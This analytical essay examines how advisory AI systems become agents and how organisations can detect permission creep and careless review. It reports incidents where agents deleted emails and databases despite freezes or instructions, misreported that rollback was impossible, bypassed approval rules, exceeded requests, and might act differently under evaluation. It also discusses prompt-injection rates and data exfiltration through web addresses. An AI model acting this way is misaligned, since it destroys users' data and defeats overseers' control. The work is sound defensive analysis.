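Liability hasn't clearly kept people involved in lending decisions. Courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth awarded applicants €1,000 and €3,000 in damages, which SCHUFA planned to contest. All the lawsuits that PayTechLaw describes were against SCHUFA, although the lenders decide how carefully to read an application. Liability would do more to preserve human checking if it fell on the lenders.

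Licensing slows change but doesn't prevent it. European regulators certified the automatic TCAS mode, and Airbus then made it standard on new aircraft. Regulators also approved giving insulin pumps control, and Utah waived its normal rules for AI prescriptions. Licensing can also remove a reason to stay advisory. An AI mammogram reader counts as a device in the United States whether or not a radiologist makes the final decision, so its maker can't avoid the device rules by keeping a radiologist involved.

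Fear of irreversible harm does not by itself explain why some systems stay advisory. It may be a reason to keep a radiologist, since a woman can die after a late diagnosis. But a mid-air collision is at least as irreversible, and there the same fear led Airbus to automate. It matters more whether the person prevents more serious errors than she causes. Pilots respond incorrectly to many collision alerts, so automating the manoeuvre may reduce the danger. A refused loan is usually easier to put right than either harm, yet lenders appear to have followed the score most closely.

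Professional resistance explains little in these cases. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, did not reject automatic collision avoidance. Its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* asked that pilots be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance or leave it to the autopilot, and Airbus's mode allows both. In breast screening, medical researchers led the trial. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results might justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists. Utah's medical licensing board objected to AI prescriptions, but the state continued its pilot programme.

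The cost of human review is the explanation that best fits these cases. An airliner carries pilots whether or not they fly the TCAS manoeuvre, so automating it saves no wages. This may be one reason airlines were slow to activate the automatic mode on older aircraft, despite its apparent safety benefits. A second radiologist is expensive and often hard to find, and the MASAI trial tested doing without one for most scans. Credit checks are the extreme case, because SCHUFA handles about 320,000 inquiries a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 53,000 hours, or a full working day for about 6,700 people.

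Three cases can't establish that cost is the main cause, and the aircraft also suggest a simpler one. Airbus found that some older aircraft had everything the automatic mode needed, but their airlines had not activated it. Those systems stayed advisory even though regulators allowed the change and Airbus encouraged it. This lasts only until an airline replaces the aircraft, because the new one comes with the automatic mode installed.

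## Whether read-only access is a secure limit

A company that wants an AI system to stay advisory can give it read-only access. This limit is technically secure if the software's attempts to make changes fail. Even then, the people who control the permissions can remove the limit in seconds, so whether it lasts depends on them.

### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct by text message. In posts that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted on his blog, she says she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting them anyway.

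The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger "compaction". A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue concluded that this summary had left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox never produced enough text to need a summary, so the problem couldn't have appeared there.

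Her screenshot shows four messages sent over three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything", while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to end the program. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed something.

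Accounts differ on how much she lost. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. A command in the screenshot refers to moving them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

### Instructions and credentials

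An app can ask for permission to read a user's Gmail but not change it. The app then receives a credential, a digital key that Google's servers check with every request. If OpenClaw had held only a read-only key, the servers would have refused each deletion, whatever the summary had left out. The model could still have produced the commands, but Yue would have seen a list of errors and lost no emails.

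As Wang and colleagues put it, a ban typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against other requests. Suppose a model obeys such a ban 99.99% of the time. If its failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 actions is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Real failures tend to come in clusters. For example, once the summary had dropped Yue's instruction, every later action was at risk. A read-only key doesn't become less reliable with use. Someone may set it up wrongly, but an engineer can check for that beforehand by trying to delete a test message.

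Another weakness of instructions is that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from ones a stranger has put in an email or a web page. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and models have become much better at resisting it. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 of these attacks ten times each. Without any permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, and in auto mode none did. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when it had full access and almost 6% with its own automated reviewer.

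Those results are encouraging for users of Claude, but Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. Attacks optimised against the current models might succeed more often. Even at a 0.09% success rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about nine times, and sending emails costs almost nothing.

Auto mode is a limit somewhere between instructing a model not to make changes and withholding the key it needs to make them. A separate model checks each proposed action, but that model can misjudge a case. Rejecting write requests made with a read-only key doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

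### The deleted database at Replit

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing it under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

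The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database wouldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. A model generates an explanation whenever a user asks for one, so this reply is poor evidence of what went wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the development database, where programmers try things out, from the production database that customers rely on. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the separation would "prevent this categorically". That is a fair description if the development agent has no credentials for the production database, because the model's decisions then can't affect it.

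Masad also promised a planning-only mode, which appeared about six weeks later in Replit's *September 5, 2025* release notes. In this mode, the agent reads a project and gives advice without changing anything. Unlike the separation of databases, it protects only users who switch it on. On its plan mode page, Replit doesn't explain whether the agent loses its editing tools or is only told not to use them.

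For a time, Replit's software "silently ignored" users who turned on plan mode partway through a conversation, according to the company's *April 3, 2026* release notes. With no error message to warn them, they could have believed their projects were safe when the agent could still change them. Replit doesn't say in the notes how long the fault lasted or whether anyone lost work.

### Whether people leave the limit in place

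Replit's later changes show how a company can loosen a limit that works. On one of its current help pages, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. A user who follows this advice is relying on an instruction, as Yue did. Plan mode may still be available, since another help page describes the switch.

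In October 2026, fifteen months after the deletion, Replit introduced an agent that investigates faults in customers' live apps and tests possible fixes. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes an experimental setting that publishes those fixes automatically. The setting is off by default and doesn't reconnect the databases that Replit separated, but it lets the agent change a live product without review. Replit had also begun to offer daily backups of production databases, which make some mistakes easier to undo.

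Few people turn on a limit that is off by default. GitHub offers a read-only mode for AI tools that connect to it through MCP, and Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users enable it. Some of the other 83% need to make changes and others may never have heard of the mode, so they haven't necessarily rejected it.

Users also remove limits gradually. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic. The share who had written a standing rule to allow some commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

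### What counts as reading

A tool that only fetches web pages can still pass private data to whoever runs the website, because the address it requests can include text. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw known as EchoLeak, which could have let outsiders obtain companies' private data through its Copilot assistant.

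An administrator who checks tools one at a time can easily miss the danger of combining them. Suppose she approves separate tools for searching emails, reading web pages, and querying a customer database. Even if none of them can alter a record, together they may leak customers' details. Model Context Protocol makes the same point about email search, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has.

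Reading can also change things. When an assistant opens an email, the mail program may mark it as read, and an owner who looks only at unread messages will then miss it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves the city a user asks about, updates her profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool's description mentions none of these extra actions, though the developer may have had an innocent reason for them, such as improving later recommendations.

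They call a tool inconsistent if it does something other than what its description promises, or if it has effects that the description leaves out. In symbols, with F for function and E for effects, a tool is inconsistent if

F(actual) ≠ F(claimed), or E(actual) ⊄ E(claimed)

Researchers compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers. They asked an AI model two separate questions about each tool: whether the description and code matched, and whether they conflicted. If the answers disagreed, the model made a third judgement. It found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900.

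Fewer than one tool in ten secretly changes things, because the most common fault was a description that promised more than the tool could do, which doesn't widen anyone's access. A small number of servers accounted for most of the faulty tools, so a company that chooses its suppliers carefully may come across few of them.

An MCP tool's read-only label is only a declaration by the tool's author. Under the standard, apps should assume that a tool with no label can make destructive changes, but they vary in how strictly they do so. For a guarantee, the standard's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

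A read-only label that is accurate about one part of a product can mislead people about another. Replit lets users share a chat that colleagues can read but not edit. The shared chat includes links to the project's development servers, and Releasebot reproduces Replit's warning that these servers are live, not read-only previews.

### Permissions that are too broad or last too long

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a cloud role that would have given full administrative control of the account, and Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch. Anthropic chose to publicise this incident and two others while promoting auto mode, so they don't show how often Claude makes such mistakes.

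It shows why overly broad permissions are easy to miss. A full administrator can read the bills, so the person who asked would have found that everything worked. When a permission is too narrow, the task fails and somebody complains within minutes, but an overly broad one causes no problems until someone or something misuses it. People who adjust permissions until the errors stop will therefore tend to grant too much access.

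The same mistake could happen with an AI system that only gives advice. If Claude had recommended the administrator role and an employee had set it up herself, the account would have been just as exposed. A permission check on Claude wouldn't have helped, because the employee would have made the change.

Permissions can also be broader than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used a key that had been issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. A reviewer who saw the key's stated purpose would have had little reason to suspect this.

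In December 2025 an Amazon engineer assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to production. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had an actual approval rule, not just an instruction to the model, but the rule failed because Kiro was working with the engineer's permissions when it should have had narrower ones of its own.

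Some access continues after the reason for granting it has gone. Microsoft's Copilot could still return material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it used saved copies. Some of it included passwords and other secrets. Copilot could cause this harm without write access because it had read the repositories while they were public.

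### How often authority spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, a term they define broadly enough to include chatbots. In 44 of them, or about 6%, permissions or decisions that a user had delegated for one purpose spread to other purposes. The Kiro and Copilot incidents are among the 44.

The incidents come from two public collections that together contain 3,754 records. The researchers picked out candidates by product name, by the label "agentic", and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources, and excluded 255. They then developed twelve types of failure from the incidents. One incident can belong to several types.

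Two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents. Their agreement on the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good agreement for judgements based on press reports.

The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had initially passed over and found that 23 were relevant. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 228, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant incidents in the two collections. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, so the list of types looks more reliable than the counts.

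Of the 44 cases, 28 involved systems that worked with high autonomy (about 12% of the high-autonomy incidents) and 16 involved systems that kept the user involved at each step (about 4% of the other incidents). Wang and colleagues are right to draw no conclusion from such differences, because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent and journalists choose which failures to report. The high-autonomy category also includes both systems whose users approve a plan in advance and systems whose users only see a summary afterwards.

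The study can't show how often permissions spread in practice, since nobody knows how many systems ran without an incident, and harmless permission creep would rarely reach a public collection. The 44 cases also don't measure how many advisers became agents. They include a lawsuit in which users alleged that Apple's Siri had recorded conversations without being called and passed data to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability.

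In a much larger group of 261 incidents, systems went beyond what the user had asked for. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that could only report would have returned a list.

### Influence without access

A navigation app can change the traffic in a town even though drivers control the cars. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour use a main road, and 1,200 of the drivers follow the same app. When traffic slows, the app advises a quarter of its users to take a residential street that normally carries 50 cars an hour. If they all comply, the street carries 350 cars an hour, seven times as many as before.

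Each driver chose freely and may have saved two minutes. The residents bear the noise and danger, although they may never have used the app. An inspector who examined the app's permissions would find that it only reads locations and displays maps, just as it did before traffic filled the street.

The size of the effect depends on how many people receive the advice and how far it changes what they do:

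people affected = number advised × (share who act with the advice − share who would have acted anyway)

In this example it is 300 × (1 − 0), if none of the 300 would have found the street themselves. An adviser with ten million users could change 100,000 decisions by swaying 1% of its users. A human adviser can be just as persuasive, but rarely speaks to so many people at once.

Advice can also change the facts it was based on. The residential street was clear when the app recommended it, but it may be congested once 300 extra drivers arrive. The app will then detect the new traffic and send people somewhere else.

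Read-only access therefore limits what a system can do directly but not what it can cause people to do. The experts in the coin-flip trial made every decision themselves, and so does a bank that always follows a credit score. If developers train a system to be persuasive, the danger Yudkowsky saw in optimised explanations applies however few permissions the system has.

### What a strong limit needs and what it costs

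An AI system needs its own account with a read-only key, because with its user's login it can do everything the user can. The drawback is that the user has to carry out the advice herself. With a read-only key, OpenClaw could have listed hundreds of emails for Yue to delete, but couldn't have deleted them even after she agreed. Some services don't offer narrow enough keys, and some assistants don't accept them; OpenAI's dots reportedly didn't accept them for cloud drives.

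*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for telecom networks that enforces limits outside the model. A language model may interpret requests and draft changes to the network's settings, but separate systems verify the changes, check that they are authorised, carry them out and reverse them if necessary. The paper is a survey and a proposal, so it doesn't measure how many failures this prevents. Engineers have to write the rules in advance, and the rules will sometimes block a sensible change that nobody had foreseen. If the outside systems approve changes without a person, the arrangement is no longer advisory, though it may still be safe.

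An assistant that reads private files should be able to contact only approved destinations. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this. Its rules never allow Claude to send code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Restricting destinations severely limits research, because an assistant that can't visit unfamiliar websites can't compare new suppliers. A company could use one assistant for private files and another for the web, but an employee would then have to carry information between them and could paste in something confidential.

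**Expiring grants.** Access can end with the task or after a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that a forgotten permission lapses instead of remaining in force. But somebody has to renew the permissions that are still needed. If a company has 200 connections that expire every 30 days, an administrator has to handle about 2,400 renewals a year and may start to approve them by habit, as people do with other frequent requests. Expiry also doesn't erase information that the system has already copied, as the owners of the GitHub repositories discovered.

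A company that adopted all four measures could prevent accidents like Yue's and Lemkin's. The measures wouldn't help a shop owner whose assistant leaves an urgent message out of its summary, or an employee who follows its advice to give someone an administrator role. They also wouldn't reduce the traffic on the residential street, because the app had no access to remove.

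## How to detect that an advisory system is becoming an agent

A company that gives its AI system read-only access still needs to notice if someone later adds write access or if employees stop checking the advice. These changes leave different traces, so the company has to track several numbers, drawn from its permission settings, its activity logs and a regular test of the employees who check the advice.

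### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula | Data source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Number held now, and number added since the last release | Credentials and tool lists | One broad permission can allow more than 20 narrow ones |
| Write share | Write calls ÷ all calls | Tool logs | Extra reading lowers the share even if writing grows |
| Unedited acceptance | Proposals accepted without changes ÷ all proposals | Approval records | A better AI and a worse reviewer both raise it |
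| Review ratio | Time spent on a proposal ÷ time needed to read it | Timestamps from the review screen | People can leave a proposal open without reading it |
| Standing approval | Sessions in which a rule approves actions in advance ÷ all sessions | User settings | The rule may cover only harmless actions or nearly everything |
| Irreversible share | Actions nobody can undo ÷ all actions | Tool logs, sorted by hand | The result depends on what counts as an action |
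| Catch rate | Planted errors stopped ÷ planted errors shown | A regular test | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors |

A strictly advisory system should have no write permissions, write calls, standing approvals or irreversible actions. The first write permission is therefore a warning, even without a statistical test.

Once a system can write, the office should record the number of write calls as well as their share of all calls. Suppose an assistant makes 50 write calls out of 1,000 in one quarter and 100 out of 4,000 in the next. Its write share falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though it makes twice as many changes.

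Tracking only the median can also miss a change. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Approval records need to show who approved each action. OpenAI calls the use of an AI reviewer in Codex "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A log that only counted approvals could look the same after the swap, even though people no longer saw the requests.

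### Why a 97% acceptance rate proves little

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching an AI system's bad proposals. Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them bad. A careful reviewer rejects those 30 and accepts the other 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random also accepts 97%, but on average lets through about 29 of the bad proposals.

If p is the share of proposals that are bad, q the catch rate and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

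acceptance = 1 − [p × q + (1 − p) × f]

The careful reviewer has q = 100% and f = 0, while the careless one has q = f = 3%. Acceptance depends on three unknowns, so it isn't enough to determine any of them.

A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. In this example, reviewers never reject a good proposal:

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Acceptance | Errors let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
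| At the start | 5% | 60% | 97.0% | 20 |
| The AI improves | 2% | 60% | 98.8% | 8 |
| Reviewers grow careless | 5% | 24% | 98.8% | 38 |

An office can separate these cases by having an independent person check a random sample of proposals before the reviewers see them. Azevedo measures masking, in which reviewers' corrections hide the AI's errors, by dividing the share of finished work that is right by the share that the AI got right unaided. This ratio falls towards 1 if the AI becomes nearly perfect, but also if reviewers stop correcting it, so the office also needs to know the AI's unaided accuracy.

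### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Someone outside the team takes a case the office has already handled, changes one detail so that the recommendation becomes wrong, and adds the case to the reviewers' queue. The software keeps a hidden list of these cases and cancels any that a reviewer approves, so the test harms nobody. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

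Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in one quarter and 40% in the next. To judge whether this is a real decline, the office can compare the fall with its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. With n planted errors in each quarter, it is

√[q₁(1 − q₁)/n + q₂(1 − q₂)/n]

With 100 planted errors a quarter, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so a fall of 20 points is about 2.9 standard errors. If the reviewers had not changed, a fall that large would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. With 20 planted errors, the standard error is 15.5 points, so the same fall is about 1.3 standard errors and would happen by chance about once in ten comparisons. That is too often for the office to rely on the fall as a sign that the reviewers have changed.

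A small test also misses real declines. If the office raises an alarm only when the measured decline exceeds two standard errors, it will detect a true decline from 60% to 40% about four times in five with 100 planted errors a quarter, but only about one time in four with 20. Detecting a decline from 60% to 50% four times in five would take about 400 planted errors a quarter.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices every impossible date may still miss an urgent case marked as routine. The test may also make reviewers more alert, since they see more errors than usual. This benefits the office, but it may raise the measured catch rate above what it would be without the test.

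### An appointments office over four quarters

A hypothetical hospital office handles 6,000 referral letters from family doctors each quarter. An AI assistant reads each letter and proposes a clinic, a level of urgency and a date. It makes about ten read calls for each proposal. A clerk takes about a minute to check the proposal against the letter, then enters the booking herself.

At the start of the second quarter, a software update gives the assistant permission to create bookings and text patients, but nobody uses either function yet. In the third quarter, the manager lets the assistant make about half of the bookings after a clerk clicks "approve". In the fourth quarter, it makes nearly all bookings and texts the patients, and clerks can approve routine bookings in advance.

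| Measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions held | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Write share of all calls | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| Proposals accepted unedited | 96% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Median review ratio, where a clerk reviewed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sessions under standing approval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Irreversible share of write calls | none made | none made | 0% | 50% |
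| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 60 | 52 | 40 | 24 |

In the example, the first sign of permission creep is a rise in the number of write permissions, a quarter before the assistant changes anything. Other systems would follow the same order, because a write call can't succeed until somebody grants the permission. The hospital could use that quarter to decide whether it wants the assistant to book appointments.

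Rubber-stamping appears first in the review ratio. The ratio is based on thousands of reviews each quarter, so chance can't explain a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The catch rate also falls in the second quarter, but by only 1.1 standard errors, and the decline isn't clear until the third. In a real office, the catch rate could fall first, for example if clerks kept each letter open while thinking about something else. Clerks may also read faster because they have learned where doctors write the urgent information. A falling review ratio is therefore a reason to plant more errors, but it doesn't prove that anyone has become careless.

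Acceptance rises by just two points over the year, while the catch rate falls by more than half. If 4% of proposals are wrong and clerks catch real errors as often as planted ones, 96 errors get through in the first quarter and about 182 in the fourth. A manager who watched only acceptance might think the assistant was improving.

The last fall in the catch rate, from 40% to 24%, happened because about 40 of the 100 planted errors came up in sessions with standing approval, where nobody saw them. Clerks caught 24 of the remaining 60, which is still 40%, so the fall doesn't show that they became less careful. Removing the standing approvals, rather than giving clerks more training, would reverse it.

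The irreversible share rises to 50% because the assistant now sends one text for each booking, and a clerk can cancel a booking but can't unsend a text. The texts make up only 8% of all calls, including reads, and a supplier could truthfully quote that lower figure.

### What each party can see

Only the hospital can calculate all seven measures, because it controls the review screen and can plant errors. It may still need its supplier's help to get the logs, and should ask for this in the contract.

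A model provider sees far more deployments but less of each one. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but can't reliably link the separate requests that arrive from a customer's software. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders actually takes place. To protect privacy, its analysis leaves out any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers, so a change at one hospital might never appear.

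Even complete sessions can be hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help or because they had stopped paying attention.

Governments can watch the tools that developers publish. Stein worked with the Bank of England on his count of MCP tools, and found more action tools for high-stakes finance jobs than the pattern across other occupations would predict. Such a count can give a regulator early warning of payment agents, but it would not show that the appointments assistant had gained two permissions, because the hospital's connections are private. Stein also notes that agents may eventually write their own tools as they need them, so fewer would be published.

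### Checking a permission before granting it

Counting permissions doesn't show what each one allows. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, can check what a permission allows before anyone grants it. NVIDIA explains that each agent runs in a sandbox, and a separate program compares the agent's outgoing requests with a policy that lists what it may do. That program can let the agent read from a service while blocking it from writing there.

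OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to examine the policy itself. It can prove that the permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identify a specific action that exceeds it. The prover covers every action that its model of the policy can represent, whereas a tester can try only some of the actions the policy allows.

An early version, which zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, proposed in March, asked whether data could leave the sandbox and whether an agent could write despite a policy meant to be read-only. In May, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, proposed comparing each new policy with the old one. The prover would flag a change if it newly allowed any of the following:

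- a connection to the internal addresses where cloud services may hand out credentials
- a connection to a service for which the agent has a credential, made by a program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect
- the use of a credential with a service that the program couldn't previously reach with one
- a new type of request, such as one that writes, to a service that the program already reaches with a credential

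Agents can ask for these changes themselves. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can respond to a refused request by proposing a narrow new rule, which a developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. Under the May proposal, every change would still go to a person by default, but an operator could choose to have unflagged changes approved automatically, in about a second, while flagged ones waited for a reviewer. The proposal would also cut the default access to GitHub from read-write to read-only, so an agent would have to ask before its first write.

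In a demonstration, an agent requested permission to read a public file and got automatic approval. It then requested permission to write a file to GitHub, and the prover flagged the request because it involved a credential. A script approved the request in place of a human reviewer, and the agent wrote the file. The prover therefore detected the new permission, but the demonstration didn't test whether a person would have judged the request well.

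The May version of the proposal didn't distinguish read-only credentials from those that also allow writing. Its four criteria also wouldn't flag access to an ordinary new website without a credential, even though an agent can leak private text by putting it in a web address. The proposal was still a draft in late May 2026, so later versions may have closed these gaps.

This kind of check can detect permission creep on the day it happens, but not rubber-stamping, because the policy stays the same when clerks stop reading what they approve.

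### Identities, registries and official guidance

If an assistant works under a clerk's login, the hospital's logs may attribute its bookings to her, in which case nobody can calculate the write share. The assistant therefore needs its own account for monitoring as well as security. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to develop standards for AI agents, including standards for identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

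The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments from companies and the public on a planned NIST project, without setting any requirements. It asked how authorisation rules should change when an agent gets new tools, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. It also asked how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof and link its actions to the person who authorised them.

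The project leaves out systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. This makes sense for work on agents, but some advisory systems would come into its scope only after they had started to do more than that. NIST was still working on the subject in the autumn. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

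Public registries of MCP servers list tools, but they are incomplete. Stein found that the official registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery's in February 2026. These registries also don't show who has given which tool to which agent. To detect permission creep, a hospital needs its own registry of AI systems that records each system's owner and permissions, the date and reason for each grant, and an expiry date. Comparing the registry with last quarter's would show how many permissions were added. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, an existing standard that companies could use to create, update and revoke agent identities across many services.

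Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have issued joint guidance on agents, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns against checking permissions only at deployment. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and never reviews it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do these things.

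In another scenario, an agent's job is to install software updates. Someone also asks it to "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. An office that relies on logs to calculate its write share should therefore store them where the AI system can't change them.

Official advice differs from Anthropic's on how closely people should supervise agents. After an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in August that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that requiring approval of every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene. An office could help find out whether approval works there by planting errors among the actions its clerks review. Catching 60% of them would show that approval is useful, while catching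 only 3% would suggest that it mostly adds delay.

### What to do after an alarm

Each new write permission needs its own risk assessment, because permissions added in the same update can carry very different risks. In the appointments office, a clerk can correct a wrong booking before anyone tells the patient, but a wrong text may lead a patient to miss an urgent appointment. The hospital could let the assistant create bookings but have clerks send the texts. It should also assess the permissions together, since a wrong booking does more harm if an automatic text follows it.

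Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would lapse when a developer added a tool. They also argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its abilities. A hospital has the same choice when an update would give the system more access than the hospital wants.

The hospital can also set each permission to expire after a quarter and renew it only if a recent test supports this. Azevedo models how evidence goes out of date. In his example, an AI that is right 80% of the time gets credit for only 67%, because he discounts old results and assumes nothing in their place. If the office collected new results half as often, the credit would fall to 57%. A system that nobody had tested recently would lose authority, even if it had made no known mistakes.

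If the assistant performs badly, the hospital can make it advisory again by withdrawing its write credential. Clerks would then have to go back to entering the bookings themselves. At two minutes each, 6,000 bookings take 200 hours a quarter, so the hospital can do this only if it still has enough staff who know how to enter them. It could practise by switching off write access for one day each quarter, which would also show how long the work takes.

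Withdrawing the credential doesn't help if the clerks have stopped reading, because they will type in the wrong recommendations themselves. The hospital could give each clerk fewer proposals, or ask her to judge a letter's urgency before she sees the assistant's answer. Another round of planted errors would show whether either change had worked.

### Rules triggered by a change

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a supplier substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a change is substantial if it happens after release, the supplier didn't plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer that makes such a change takes on the supplier's duties.

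If the appointments assistant counted as high-risk, adding the power to book could qualify as a substantial modification. But a supplier could avoid this by including automatic booking in its original assessment, even if it sold the product as an adviser for the first two years. That would at least force the supplier to consider the risks of booking before release. The clerks' declining attention would not trigger a new assessment, but the Act also requires customers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems. The clerks' catch rate would be useful evidence of whether customers are doing so.

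In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what their risks and benefits are. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

This resembles a staged handover, because the manufacturer sets out the tests in advance and an outside body reviews them. However, the manufacturer can't use a plan to change a device's intended use. Software that recommends insulin doses would probably need a new application before it could control a pump. The plans also apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover the decision-support software that Congress exempted or an assistant that only books appointments.

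### Costs, privacy and conflicts of interest

If each planted error takes ten minutes to prepare and one minute to review, 100 of them take about 18 hours a quarter. The clerks in the example would spend 100 hours a quarter checking real proposals carefully, so the test adds almost a fifth to review time. A small clinic with 300 proposals a quarter could hardly plant 100 errors, because they would make up 25% of the queue. Several clinics could pool their results, but the average might hide one clinic where nobody was checking.

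The review ratio also requires the hospital to record how long each clerk spends on each letter, and it could use these records to discipline slow clerks. Keeping only totals for the whole team reduces this risk. The catch rate is also a poor basis for judging individuals. If ten clerks share 100 planted errors, each sees about ten, so the standard error of one clerk's catch rate is about 15 percentage points.

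People can also improve the numbers without improving the work. If the hospital sets a minimum review time, clerks can open a letter and wait. If it counts permissions, a supplier can replace five narrow ones with a single broad one. Clerks may warn one another about planted errors, particularly if the same ones are reused. The AI may also behave differently during evaluations, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns agents may do. Varying the planted errors and checking real bookings afterwards would make some of this harder.

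The people best placed to measure the change often benefit from it. A manager judged on waiting times has little reason to report that clerks have stopped checking, and a supplier that sells an automatic booking feature wants customers to use it. The hospital could have its patient-safety team run the test and report to the board. An insurer could also require the test. The share of planted errors that clerks catch shows whether they are checking, as long as someone other than the manager plants the errors.
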